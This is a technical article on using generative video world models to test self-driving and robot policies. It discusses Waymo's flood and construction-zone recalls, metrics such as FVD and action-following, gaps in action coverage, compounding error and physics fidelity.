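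In one scene, a policy told to grab the red block touched a person's hand. In another, a policy told to "close the laptop" did so without moving a pair of scissors that was in the way, which could have broken the screen. That policy had performed best on ordinary tasks, and a tester who scored only task completion would have recorded a success.

Both dangers recurred when the researchers staged the scenes with real props, which is good evidence that the simulator can find real dangers. However, the study gives only examples and does not report how many scenarios the critic kept, how many rollouts were unsafe, or what share of the unsafe ones recurred with props. Its more than 1,600 physical trials mostly tested other predictions, such as which policy would perform best.

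Repeating unsafe rollouts with props can expose false alarms but can't reveal dangers the simulator missed. To find those, the researchers would also need to stage scenes in which the simulated robot behaved safely. An 8-second rollout is also too short to show some of the hazards they consider. For example, a robot that leaves plastic on a stove may cause no visible damage until later.

### Training data or test

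Developers also train policies on generated scenes. A training clip with mistakes can still be useful, because developers can measure whether the trained policy does better on real data. But in a test, a mistake in the scene can directly change the result.

NVIDIA's Cosmos-Drive-Dreams generates synthetic driving video as training data. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, this video improved driving policies and perception (recognizing things like lanes and vehicles). OpenDriveLab's *World Engine* generates variations on real rare events to find and correct a policy's weaknesses. *CriticalScenes* and *RiskStage* also produce training material. Once the search finds a threat and a way to avoid it, the escape can serve as an example of what the policy should have done.

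NVIDIA also trained the world model OmniDreams to output a driving path instead of video, and ran the resulting policy in 574 reconstructed scenes. The policy had collisions in 4.2 percent of them, compared with 6.9 percent for Alpamayo 1.5, which has about five times as many parameters. Most of the difference came from rear collisions. The result suggests that learning to predict video helps a model drive, but OmniDreams had learned from recorded video, so this isn't evidence that generated clips make good training data.

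Using one simulator for both training and testing is risky. A policy trained on generated floods might learn to brake for the way that simulator draws water. It would then pass the simulator's flood tests but could still drive into a real flood. Real footage or scenes from another simulator would give a more independent test.

### Does generation cover the long tail?

Rare road events form a long tail of many kinds of event, each too uncommon to appear often in recorded driving. Waymo says its model can generate "virtually any scene" and that this prepares its cars for rare situations long before they meet them. NVIDIA makes a similar claim for OmniDreams. Even a simulator that can generate any scene covers the long tail only if its users request the right scenes.

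The number of possible scenes grows quickly as testers vary more conditions. Waymo's six times of day and five kinds of weather give 30 versions of one flooded street. A tester might also vary the water's depth and speed, the speed limit, the distance at which the water becomes visible and the traffic behind the car. Five values for each would give 93,750 versions of a single hazard. The automatic searches described above wouldn't help much, because they vary the movements of vehicles and not the depth of water.

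Waymo's simulated flood, shown in February 2026, covered a suburban cul-de-sac in stagnant water with furniture floating in it. On 20 April, an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt.

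Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that "may slow but not stop" on higher-speed roads when they detect a flooded lane that may be impassable, according to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo left the field for the cause blank.

The car had detected the flood, so it might well have passed a test of whether it could recognise one. The defect was in how it responded on a fast road, which is hard to test in a cul-de-sac. If a car can brake at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, the formula above gives a stopping distance of about 5 metres from 10 miles per hour and 49 metres from 40. On the faster road, the car has to decide much earlier, while it can see less of the water, and traffic behind may also make a full stop dangerous. A useful flood test would have to include high speed, a limited view of the water and following traffic.

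Waymo's first response, on the day of the incident, was to change its maps and tighten its weather restrictions to keep its cars away from such roads. NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy. In November, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several cars had caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets, and that Waymo had paused its service in San Francisco. Five days later, it paused rides across the Bay Area before the next storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Anyone who generates flood tests now has to decide whether a car passes if it stays out of deep water but blocks the street.

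Construction zones are a much more obvious hazard, and NVIDIA includes them in the 5,000 clips it set aside to evaluate OmniDreams. Yet they led to Waymo's next recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles capable of driving on freeways without a human driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way.

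According to the filing, the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A simulated freeway containing only cones could reveal the recognition failure. To reveal the mistaken priority, the tester would need to add another hazard nearby that gave the car a reason to drive between the cones. Testing hazards one at a time would miss that combination.

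Waymo promised software improvements in the version that NHTSA received on 17 June. The 2 July update describes software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight and slows the car when it may be inside one. All of Waymo's driverless cars had this software by 29 June, but Waymo still had to pause freeway rides in November because of incidents in construction zones.

Generation becomes much more useful once a failure is known. Engineers can reproduce the San Antonio road and vary the speed, the water and the traffic thousands of times. Waymo can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into simulations, which could help engineers base tests on the many real floods that drivers film but Waymo's own cars never encounter.

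The recall filings don't mention simulated tests. According to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road*, Waymo reviewed flooded-road scenarios after the incident and found room for improvement. The public record does not show which tests it had run before. Perhaps nobody had generated a flood on a fast road, so the tests were incomplete. Perhaps the car had stopped correctly in a simulated flood but failed in a real one, which would point to a fault in the simulator. Or the car may have failed in simulation too, and Waymo may have judged the risk acceptable or relied on its weather restrictions.

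## Realistic pictures and correct responses to actions

A generated video of a flooded street is useful for testing a driving policy only if the car in the video slows down when the policy brakes. Developers often report how realistic their video looks, but a model can generate a convincing street and still respond wrongly to braking or steering.

### What FVD measures

FVD, the usual score for realism, compares a set of generated clips with a set of real ones. A network that has learned to recognise events in video turns each clip into a list of numbers, called features, that summarise its appearance and motion. A program then calculates the average μ of the features in each set, and their covariance Σ, which records how much they vary and how they vary together. The score is:

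FVD = ‖μᵣ − μg‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σg − 2(ΣᵣΣg)^½)

Here r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The score rises if the average generated clip differs from the average real one, or if the generated clips are more or less varied than the real ones. The score is zero if the two sets match exactly.

No action appears in this formula. Suppose the real set contains 50 left turns and 50 right turns, and a simulator has its steering reversed, so that every command to turn left produces a flawless right turn. The generated set also contains 50 turns each way, so its FVD is close to zero even though the simulator got every command wrong. A simulator that ignored the steering wheel and chose a direction at random would score about as well. FVD depends only on the overall mix of videos:

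p(o) = Σₐ p(o | a) p(a)

A closed-loop test depends on each p(o | a) separately, and many different sets of responses add up to the same mix.

FVD scores from different studies are also hard to compare, because the score depends on details such as the number of clips. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025) lists an FVD of 89.4 for Vista, an open driving model from 2024. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) measured 151.3 for the same model in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*.

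### Measuring the response to an action

Action-following is the degree to which the generated world moves as the commanded action requires. *ACT-Bench* (Arai, Ishihara and colleagues, 2024) measures it in driving models by pairing short clips from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, with paths for the car to follow next. Given a clip and a path, the world model generates the video that comes next. A separate network, the estimator, then infers from that video which manoeuvre the car performed and where it went.

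This gives two measures. The manoeuvre match is the share of rollouts in which the car performed the commanded manoeuvre, such as curving left or stopping. The average displacement error is the mean distance between the commanded positions pₜ and the estimated positions p̂ₜ at T moments in the rollout:

average displacement error = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖

If the command is a left curve but the video shows the car going straight, the manoeuvre doesn't match the command, and the car's distance from the commanded path grows with every frame.

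Across 2,286 pairs of clips and paths, Vista performed the commanded manoeuvre 30.7 percent of the time, and often straightened curved paths. Arai and colleagues' own model, Terra, did so 44.1 percent of the time. Part of the difference may arise because Terra accepts a new command at every frame, while Vista accepts only one per round of 22 frames. Vista's car sometimes lurched sideways when a new round began.

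### Vista and Epona

Oefinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich used the same estimator to compare Vista with Epona, a 2025 model that generates one frame at a time. They used 400 clips, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres. The July 2026 comparison illustrates their proposed requirements for a simulator's results to count as evidence.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
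| FVD variant more sensitive to faulty motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Manoeuvre match (higher is better) | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Average displacement error (lower is better) | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Rollouts ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint (higher is better) | 8% | 28% |
| Time with average displacement within half a lane (higher is better) | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced more realistic video, but Epona followed commands better, so a tester who chose by FVD would have picked the model that follows commands less accurately. A 5 percent difference in FVD may mean little by itself, but the gap on the motion-sensitive variant is much larger. With 400 clips per model, the difference in manoeuvre match is also far too large to be sampling noise.

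On real video, the estimator placed the car 0.77 metres from its true position on average and identified about 94 percent of manoeuvres correctly. These errors are too small to explain the gap between the models, but they could be larger on generated video because the estimator was trained on real footage.

The last row of the table makes both models look more accurate than they were. Half a lane is 1.8 metres, but the researchers applied this limit to the running average of the displacement over the rollout. That average rose in roughly a straight line, by 1.06 metres per second for Vista and 0.53 for Epona. When a running average rises in a straight line from zero, the latest value is twice the average. The car was therefore about 3.4 metres from its commanded position after 1.6 seconds in Vista and 3.2 seconds in Epona, which is nearly the width of a lane. Some of that error may be along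 the road instead of across it.

After three seconds, when the car in the earlier example reaches the pedestrian, Vista's car would be about 6 metres from its commanded position on average. An error that large could easily turn a near miss into a collision or hide a collision. Epona was almost perfect on curves and at steady speeds, but both models were poor at starting and stopping, and a pedestrian test depends on simulating stopping accurately.

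Two models are enough to prove that realism and action-following can diverge, but not to show how often they do. The two sets of rollouts also came from different pipelines. Vista's came from the *ACT-Bench* release, while the Munich researchers generated Epona's themselves, using software that converted the commands into Epona's format. The displacement measures error against the command, not against what a real car would do. If a tester commanded a car to stop from 13 metres per second within 5 metres, a model that obeyed would get a perfect score, even though no real car could stop in that distance.

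### The same split in other models

*VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, tested 12 video models on emergency braking and lane changes and found only a weak link between realistic appearance and correct motion. The researchers combined two conventional simulators, one to draw the street and one to calculate the car's motion, so they knew the correct motion for every clip. They retrained 11 of the models on this simulated video before testing them.

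The models' rankings on visual quality and motion had a correlation of 0.39. DrivingWorld came first on motion and ninth on visual quality. These results show that visual quality is an unreliable way to choose a simulator. Visual quality and motion may still be related, since with only 12 models the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between slightly negative and about 0.8.

Vista and Epona were both among the 12, but their rankings reversed, with Epona higher on visual quality and Vista higher on motion. The difference came from the manoeuvres tested. Epona came second in emergency braking and Vista fifth, but Epona came eleventh, behind Vista, in both left and right lane changes. The Munich test had no lane changes, because Arai and colleagues found too few sideways shifts in nuScenes for their estimator to learn to recognise them. Retraining on simulated video from a camera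 behind the car may also have changed how the models behave. Even so, a tester should check action-following separately for each manoeuvre a test requires.

The results in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* show a similar reversal within one family of models. OmniDreams takes the position of everything from a map. To check whether the generated video matched it, NVIDIA ran vehicle-detection software on the video and scored how well the detected vehicles matched those in the scene. With its fast decoder, the finished model had a worse FVD than an earlier version (45.4 against 31.7) but a better vehicle-detection score (0.376 against 0.221). With its original decoder, the finished model was best on both measures, so the two can also improve together.

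*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined the question with agents that use a world model to plan. The agent proposes several plans, and the world model generates a video of each. The agent follows the most promising plan for a while, then looks around and plans again. In one task, with 551 episodes, the agent had to move around a simulated building and identify an object that was partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle.

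The agent succeeded in 50.3 percent of episodes without a world model and 58.3 percent with Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter video generator steered by text. After the researchers trained Wan2.1 further on actions paired with the views that followed, the success rate rose to 62.6 percent. With the same kind of training, a model about a tenth of the size reached 61.0 percent, which was higher than the original Wan2.1. Across models, the agent succeeded more often when the predicted views more closely matched what it would really have seen, and attractive video did not guarantee success.

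One exception was Runway Gen4, a commercial model steered only by text, which had the highest score, 64.8 percent, without the extra training. The benefit of that training was small for robot arms, where the best retrained model raised success from 44.5 to 46.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting contact and precise motion.

A world model's errors matter less in planning than in testing. A planning agent checks the actual scene after each stage, so the errors don't carry over to the next prediction. A policy tested in a generative simulator sees only generated images, so errors can build up from one prediction to the next.

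In robot benchmarks too, the models that produce the most attractive video aren't the most useful. *WorldArena* (2026) found that the commercial models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual scores but showed limited gains on measures specific to robots. Google DeepMind trained its Veo robot simulator further on recordings of robots at work, so this result doesn't apply to it directly. RoboWM-Bench, described in the survey by Wang and colleagues, offers a more direct check by working out the robot actions that a generated video implies and executing them to see whether they work.

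### Actions missing from the logs

A world model learns from what recorded drivers did, but a test may depend on something they almost never did. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. Suppose a training set contains N(o) examples of a situation o, and b(a | o) is the probability that a recorded driver chose action a in it. The expected number of examples of that action is:

n(o, a) = N(o) × b(a | o)

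The policy under test chooses actions with its own probabilities, π(a | o). Where π is high and b is close to zero, the model must extrapolate from other actions or situations. Statisticians face the same problem in off-policy evaluation, which uses records of one decision-maker to judge another.

*X-World* (2026) reports that normal driving made up 74.8 percent of its driving model's training data on the car's forward motion, and standing still made up 21.0 percent. All other behaviour, presumably including emergency braking, made up the remaining 4.2 percent.

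Late, hard swerves are probably much rarer still. If careful drivers make one every 10,000 hours, a training set of 21,500 hours, the size of NVIDIA's for *OmniDreams*, would contain about two. A faulty policy that notices pedestrians too late might swerve this way in one of every 20 rollouts. Over 10,000 rollouts, the world model would then have to predict the outcomes of 500 swerves from about two examples.

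Suppose such a policy detects a pedestrian 15 metres ahead while travelling at 13 metres per second. It is too late to stop, so the policy steers hard enough to accelerate the car sideways at 6 metres per second squared. In the 1.15 seconds it takes to reach her, a real car would move about 4 metres sideways (½ × 6 × 1.15²). A model trained almost entirely on gentle lane changes might show a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, which moves the car only 1.3 metres.

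This error could change the test result in either direction. If the car has to move 2 metres sideways to miss the pedestrian, the simulator reports a collision that the real car would have avoided. If there is a van in the next lane, the real car would hit it but the simulated car would not, so the test would miss a crash caused by the fault it was meant to find.

When ordinary code moves the car, as in AlpaSim, it can calculate the full 4 metres even if no recorded driver ever swerved. This gap in the recordings still affects the pictures, because the video model has to draw the street from an unusual position and angle during a violent movement. Mistakes in those pictures can mislead the policy.

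Recorded drivers also had reasons for their actions, and a model can learn to generate the reason along with the action. When Arai and colleagues commanded a car to slow down and stop behind another vehicle, the vehicle in front sometimes stopped too, although they had not commanded it to. The model had probably learned to associate the two events because drivers often stop when the car ahead has stopped.

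The same tendency could hide a failure to brake. Drivers who see a pedestrian at the kerb usually keep their speed only if she is waiting. A model trained on their drives could learn that a steady speed means she will wait. If a policy fails to detect her and keeps going, the model might keep her on the kerb, and the policy would pass the test. Testers can prevent this by controlling the pedestrian's movements with code. If the model generates her movements instead, training it on more footage of careful drivers would only strengthen this association.

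### How errors accumulate

In a closed loop, each chunk of video inherits the errors of the one before. Let eₖ be the error after chunk k, ε the new error that each chunk adds, and L the factor by which the model enlarges or shrinks errors already present:

eₖ₊₁ = L × eₖ + ε

A 20-second rollout at 30 frames per second and 8 frames per chunk has 75 chunks. Suppose each chunk adds a 1-centimetre error in the same direction. If earlier errors neither grow nor shrink (L = 1), the total reaches 75 centimetres. If each chunk increases earlier errors by 5 percent (L = 1.05), the total reaches 7.6 metres. If each chunk reduces them by 20 percent (L = 0.8), the total never exceeds 5 centimetres.

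A map can keep L below 1 by giving the model correct positions at the start of every chunk, but not for details the map doesn't contain, such as a building's appearance or a pedestrian's posture.

Training can make the problem worse. If a model always sees clean, real frames as its past during training, it never learns to recover from its own flawed frames, a mismatch known as exposure bias. *OmniDreams* had practice in continuing from its own output, but the quality of its video still fell over time. NVIDIA divided 20-second rollouts into four parts and measured the FVD of each:

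| Training | 0–5 s | 5–10 s | 10–15 s | 15–20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher model trained on short clips | 109.3 | 183.0 | 258.3 | 409.2 |
| Further training with a teacher that handles longer clips | 95.5 | 151.0 | 202.5 | 268.4 |

The additional training helped most at the end of the rollout, but FVD still nearly tripled between the first and last five seconds. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, the model can maintain decent picture quality for minutes. FVD doesn't measure whether the generated world still responds correctly to steering after 20 seconds, and the Munich displacement measurements cover only about four seconds.

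The policy can add to the drift. If the generated lane markings shift slightly to the left, a good policy steers left to follow them, and the model then continues from a position further from the recorded route. *HelloWorld* (2026), which connects a driving world model to NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 policy, identifies this as a central challenge of closed-loop simulation, because the model and the policy both increasingly work outside the recorded drive. *HelloWorld* also trains the model on its own output.

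*HorizonDrive* (2026) presents a closed-loop rollout in which the road and traffic stay coherent even though the planner and the world model both make errors. This is encouraging, but a coherent scene could still respond incorrectly to the planner's commands.

Robot tests often need rollouts longer than the three seconds in the pedestrian example. *ProWorld* (2026) tests a simulator for robot arms on the RoboChallenge benchmark, whose tasks often take more than half a minute.

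### Training on more varied actions

The most direct remedy for the action-coverage gap is to add the missing actions to the training data. Developers cannot ask people to drive badly on public roads, so they generate these actions in conventional simulators. *BranchDrive* (2026) describes a model trained this way, ReSim, which learns from real recordings of skilled drivers and simulated driving by unskilled ones. Such a model may also learn the simulator's mistakes. For example, if the simulated tyres grip too well in a swerve, the generated car's tyres may do the same.

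Recordings of driving show only what happened after the actions the driver took. The *BranchDrive* dataset uses CARLA, a conventional driving simulator, to produce outcomes for other actions, such as a swerve, so that a world model's predictions can be compared with them. Those outcomes are also simulated, so a prediction that matches them could still be wrong on a real road.

Robots can fail safely at many tasks, which makes real examples of failure easier to collect. A model that has seen mostly successful grasps may generate a success even when the gripper should have missed. The developers of *ProWorld* added recordings of failures and compared simulated success rates with real ones across 12 combinations of policy and task. With success rates in percent, the best-fitting lines were:

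- without failure data: simulated rate = 0.76 × real rate + 18.4
- with failure data: simulated rate = 0.82 × real rate + 10.5

According to these lines, a policy that succeeds 10 percent of the time on a real robot would appear to succeed 26 percent of the time in the simulator without the failure data and 19 percent with it. The failure data reduces the overestimate substantially, but the simulated success rate is still nearly twice the real one.

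The amount of relevant training data also matters. In *World-in-World*, increasing the extra training from 400 to 80,000 examples raised the success rate with the smaller model from 56.8 to 61.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues also warn that in unfamiliar surroundings models may fail to follow the controls and instead reproduce what was common in their original training videos.

Training a model on more examples of an action doesn't always improve its response to that action. *VehDyn* tests NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano both as released and after retraining on the benchmark's emergency stops and lane changes, with each manoeuvre described in text. Retraining cut the model's average displacement error in emergency braking from 2.2 metres to 0.9. The error fell only from 2.8 metres to 2.6 in lane changes to the right, and rose from 3.0 to 3.7 in lane changes to the left.

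## Whether the generated physics is right

A world model can respond to every brake command and still stop the car in the wrong place, because its grip on the road limits how hard it can brake. Under full braking, the deceleration in the earlier stopping-distance formula is μg, so without the delay before the brakes act the distance is:

braking distance = v² / (2μg)

Here v is the speed, g is 9.81 metres per second squared, and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, about 0.7 on dry asphalt and 0.4 on a slippery wet road. At 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour), a car stops in 16.4 metres on the dry road and 28.7 metres on the wet one. If an obstacle is 22 metres ahead, the car stops 5.6 metres short of it on the dry road but hits it at 7.2 metres per second on the wet one.

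Both outcomes would look plausible on video. One second into the braking, the two cars' positions differ by only 1.5 metres. The test result changes at a friction coefficient of 0.52, and video often can't show whether a road is above or below that value, since clear ice can look like damp asphalt.

A model that has only the picture can at best generate each outcome as often as it happens on roads that look the same:

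P(collision | image) = Σ P(collision | μ) P(μ | image)

A model trained mostly on dry roads would rarely generate a crash caused by a slippery road. It also has to keep friction constant on a given stretch of road, or the car may slide in one chunk of video and grip in the next.

Robots have the same problem with mass. A gripper with two fingers can hold an object if 2μN ≥ mg, where N is the force with which each finger presses and m is the object's mass. If each finger presses with 5 newtons and μ is 0.5, the gripper can hold a weight of up to 5 newtons. An opaque mug looks the same from the side whether it is empty or full of coffee, but an empty mug of 0.3 kilograms weighs 2.9 newtons and stays in the gripper, while the full mug weighs 5.9 newtons and slips out.

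Contact force is harder still to see. If the back of a hand resists with 50 newtons per millimetre of squeezing, a gripper that closes 3 millimetres too far presses with 150 newtons, and those 3 millimetres may cover less than a pixel. Depth matters in floods like the one behind Waymo's recall, but muddy water has the same flat surface whether it is 10 centimetres deep or a metre. A 2,000-kilogram car with an 8-square-metre underside floats once the water is about 25 centimetres above its floor, at least until water leaks in.

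### Learning laws or copying cases

Where the picture does contain enough information, a video model might learn the physics from examples. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, using simple two-dimensional videos from a conventional simulator. Each video showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls bouncing off each other, or a thrown ball falling. They trained models of 22 to 310 million parameters from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million videos. Each model received three frames, enough to work out how fast the balls were moving, and generated the rest. A program then measured the balls' speeds.

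The models were almost perfect on speeds and sizes within the training range. For the ball at constant speed, the largest model with the most data had an average error of 0.012, compared with 0.010 for the measuring program alone. The error was 0.427 outside the training range, and neither more data nor a larger model reliably reduced it.

The mistakes suggested that the models were copying the nearest training example. A model trained only on fast balls tended to speed up a slow one. After the researchers added mirrored videos to the training data, some slow balls reversed direction. In all 1,400 tests of a model trained on red balls and blue squares, it turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares.

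Kang and colleagues also found conditions in which the models did well. Errors stayed small for collisions at untrained speeds if the training data surrounded those speeds. In a harder test with falling and colliding objects, each scene used four of eight object types, which gives 70 possible combinations. Training on 60 combinations instead of six reduced the share of videos of unseen combinations that people judged physically abnormal from 67 percent to 10 percent.

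This gives some hope that a model trained on recordings of hard braking on dry roads and gentle braking on snow could simulate hard braking on snow. But such braking produces a long slide that appears in neither kind of recording, so it may be closer to the extrapolation that failed.

Newer models do better. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with six video models already trained on large video collections, including Wan2.2 and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano. They trained them further on 5,206 videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling in an earthquake. The models received the ceiling's movement and had to generate the lamp's. Before this training, none of them could produce a normal swing. The training did not reward them for satisfying an equation.

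One test used the fact that a pendulum takes longer over a wide swing than a narrow one:

T ≈ T₀ (1 + θ² / 16)

T₀ is the period of a very small swing and θ is the largest angle in radians. The exact period grows by 7.1 percent as θ increases from 10 to 60 degrees. The lamps in the training videos rarely swung that far, so this effect accounted for less than 1 percent of their squared movement. Five of the six models still reproduced the effect when given two seconds of earlier video.

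Wan also handled lamps longer and shorter than any in its training data. The periods of its swings matched the new lengths with a median error of at most 6.3 percent. The nearest training lamps differed in length by 14 to 17 percent, so a model that copied the nearest case would not have matched this closely. Li and colleagues trained two other models on the same videos, but without Wan's earlier general training. Those models fitted ordinary cases more closely than Wan, but extrapolated to new lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for Wan. Kang's models also had no general training, which may explain much of their poor extrapolation.

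The lamp videos, with their fixed camera and black background, are much simpler than street scenes, but they exposed weaknesses that better image quality wouldn't fix. When the researchers released the lamp at 60 degrees and gave HunyuanVideo 1.5 only a single frame, the generated lamp hung motionless at that angle. Given two seconds of earlier video, the same model made it swing properly. A rollout in the Veo robot simulator starts from one set of camera images, so if a test opens with a mug already tipping over, the model has to infer that the mug is falling without any earlier frames.

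The number of frames kept from each batch also affected the physics. Wan generated 48 new frames at a time, and when the researchers kept fewer of them before generating the next batch, the swing died away up to about twice as fast. A tester who shortens the batches so that a policy can react sooner might therefore also change how quickly objects slow down.

The models received the lamp's length as a number but inferred it from the picture. Li and colleagues changed the number enough that the period should have changed by 17 percent, but the period in Wan's videos typically changed by only 0.3 percent. The number had always matched the picture in the training videos, so the models could reproduce the motion without using it. A driving model could ignore a friction value in the same way. If snowy roads always came with low friction values in training, a tester who enters a low value for a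 dry-looking road may get a video of a car braking as it would on a dry road.

### Scores on filmed experiments

The best-known physics benchmark, Physics-IQ, comes from *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (2026, first released in January 2025). Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 real experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets, each twice and from three angles. A model receives the start of the footage and generates the next five seconds.

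Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found that 69 of the 198 test videos had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They corrected both and scored each video separately:

score = ¼ (S₁/R₁ + S₂/R₂ + S₃/R₃ + Eᵣ/E), with each term capped at 1

S₁, S₂ and S₃ measure how well the generated movement overlaps with the real movement. S₁ covers where the movement happens, S₂ covers where and when it happens, and S₃ covers where it happens and how strong it is. E is the pixel difference between the generated and real videos. R₁, R₂, R₃ and Eᵣ are the same measures for the two real takes. A score of 100 percent therefore means that the generated video is as close to the first take as the second take is.

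In June 2026, the six models that Rädsch and colleagues tested scored between 25 and 35. *K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November FLUX 3 had reached 51.1 and Odyssey 3 Pro 50.0. The paper's own system, also called K2V, scored 55.0. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose AI model, works out in words what will happen and directs an image editor to draw the key moments. Wan2.2, which scores 32.2 on its own, fills in the video between them. K2V would not work in a closed-loop test as it stands, because it fixes the key moments of the whole five-second video before the policy has chosen its actions.

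A higher score can also come from a less realistic spread of outcomes. *What One Sample Cannot See* (2026) examines why video models sometimes score better on physics benchmarks when they use fewer denoising steps. With very few steps, a model's output stays closer to the average of the possible futures, which lowers its squared error.

In the braking example, suppose half the roads that look like this one have a friction of 0.7 and half 0.4, so the car stops after 16.4 or 28.7 metres. A model that always generates the average, about 22.5 metres, has a squared error of 38. A model that generates each true outcome half the time is exactly right in half the tests and 12.3 metres out in the rest, for an average squared error of 76. The first model has half the error but never generates a stopping distance that occurs on either road. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Wan, whose squared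 error was clearly lower with one to three denoising steps than with four to 40.

The benchmark has other weaknesses. *What One Sample Cannot See* reports that in 14 of the 66 experiments, the two takes from the central camera are identical files. They therefore show no natural variation, and only a perfect copy could match them. Results for a hosted model can also change. With the same prompts, Sora 2 scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025 and 15.7 in April 2026, so any simulator that another company runs is worth rechecking. Physics-IQ also involves no steering or gripping, so a score of 55 doesn't give a tester an estimate of the error in metres or newtons.

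### Contact and crashes

Impacts are harder for video models than smooth motion. Li and colleagues also trained a version of Wan on videos of a block rocking on a shaking floor, as furniture does in an earthquake. A real block loses speed each time it strikes the floor, but the generated block lost only 31 percent as much. If a real block slowed by 10 percent at an impact, the generated one would slow by about 3 percent.

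The impacts survived when the researchers compressed and decoded the correct videos, so compression did not cause the fault. Giving the model correct earlier frames reduced its position error by about a fifth but left the impacts far too weak, so a tester who checked only average position error could miss the fault. These results cover one kind of impact in one model, but Li and colleagues suggest a reason that could apply more widely. An impact lasts only an instant, while a swing affects every frame.

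*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* reports that Google DeepMind's robot simulator still has difficulty simulating contact with small objects. In one rollout, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. An extra object could make a failure look like a success if it appeared in the right bowl, or cause a collision if it appeared in the gripper's path. The people who scored the videos could notice such errors, but Google DeepMind plans to automate the scoring, and the automatic scorer would have to detect them too.

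Driving models are trained on few real crashes. OmniDreams, for example, was trained on 21,500 hours of driving. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour and the American rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, that footage would contain about 0.4 injuries. The training data for general video models probably includes many more crashes, from dashcam clips and films, but film crashes are often staged.

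For many driving tests, the model doesn't need to generate the impact. If the question is whether the car hits the pedestrian, the rollout can end at first contact. When ordinary code tracks the positions, it also gives the speed at that moment, and a standard formula can estimate the severity. For example, if a car of mass m₁ hits a stationary car of mass m₂ at speed v and the two move off together, their speed is:

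m₁v / (m₁ + m₂)

A 2,000-kilogram car that hits a 1,500-kilogram one at 7.2 metres per second pushes it away at 4.1.

Ending the rollout at the collision avoids bad crash physics, but the car's motion in the seconds before still depends on friction. Some tests also have to continue past the collision, because a crash may push a car into the next lane, and a self-driving car that has hit someone must not drive on with the person underneath. In these tests, the policy needs realistic images of a situation that almost never appears in the training data.

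Robot tests can rarely stop at first contact, because the task itself is to grip, push or place things. In the Gemini test where the gripper touched a person's hand, the video showed the contact but not its force, so we can't tell from the video whether it would have hurt.

### More data

Google DeepMind expects training on more varied interactions to fix its simulator's contact errors. The experiments partly support this. Training on more combinations of objects led to far fewer abnormal videos in Kang's tests, and general training helped Wan with new lamp lengths. Robots can also collect the missing data fairly safely, for example by dropping thousands of mugs, and force sensors can record what the cameras miss. Car makers can brake hard on a test track with known friction, but they can't crash cars on a similar scale.

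Training on more ordinary video is less promising. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* points out that a model trained only on video can't try an action and see its effect, as a child playing with toys can, so it has trouble telling causes from coincidences. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) makes the same point formally, stating that without further assumptions or data on deliberate actions, a model that predicts recorded events well can still be wrong about what would happen after a different action.

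Just as a model could learn that a steady speed means the pedestrian will wait, it could learn from footage of careful drivers that cars on ice stop in time. An image does not show the friction of a particular road, so the model has to guess it. Even unlimited data could only make those guesses occur in the right proportions.

### Letting a physics engine compute the motion

A hybrid avoids much of this by having a physics engine calculate the motion and a video model draw it. AlpaSim and Cosmos 3 Sim-Transfer already work this way. The engine also lacks a value for the real road's friction, but the tester can set one, and the car will brake accordingly. Li and colleagues compared an equation of motion with the video models. With a wrong length for the lamp, the equation's error rose from 11.5 millimetres to at least 175, while Wan's stayed below 40 because it relied on the picture. The equation's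 dependence on the number it receives is a weakness when reproducing a particular scene from a photograph, but a tester needs that dependence to try several values of friction.

Some hybrids estimate the physical quantities from recordings. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) describes PIN-WM, a world model that has the equations of rigid-body motion built in and fits physical parameters during training. Chen and Zhu argue that without such constraints, a model that keeps learning from its own output can start "forgetting" friction.

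Fitting can only recover what the recordings reveal. If a car brakes at 2 metres per second squared on a level road, the friction coefficient μ must be at least 0.2, because deceleration can't exceed μg. Telling whether the coefficient is 0.4 or 0.7 requires a recording of harder braking.

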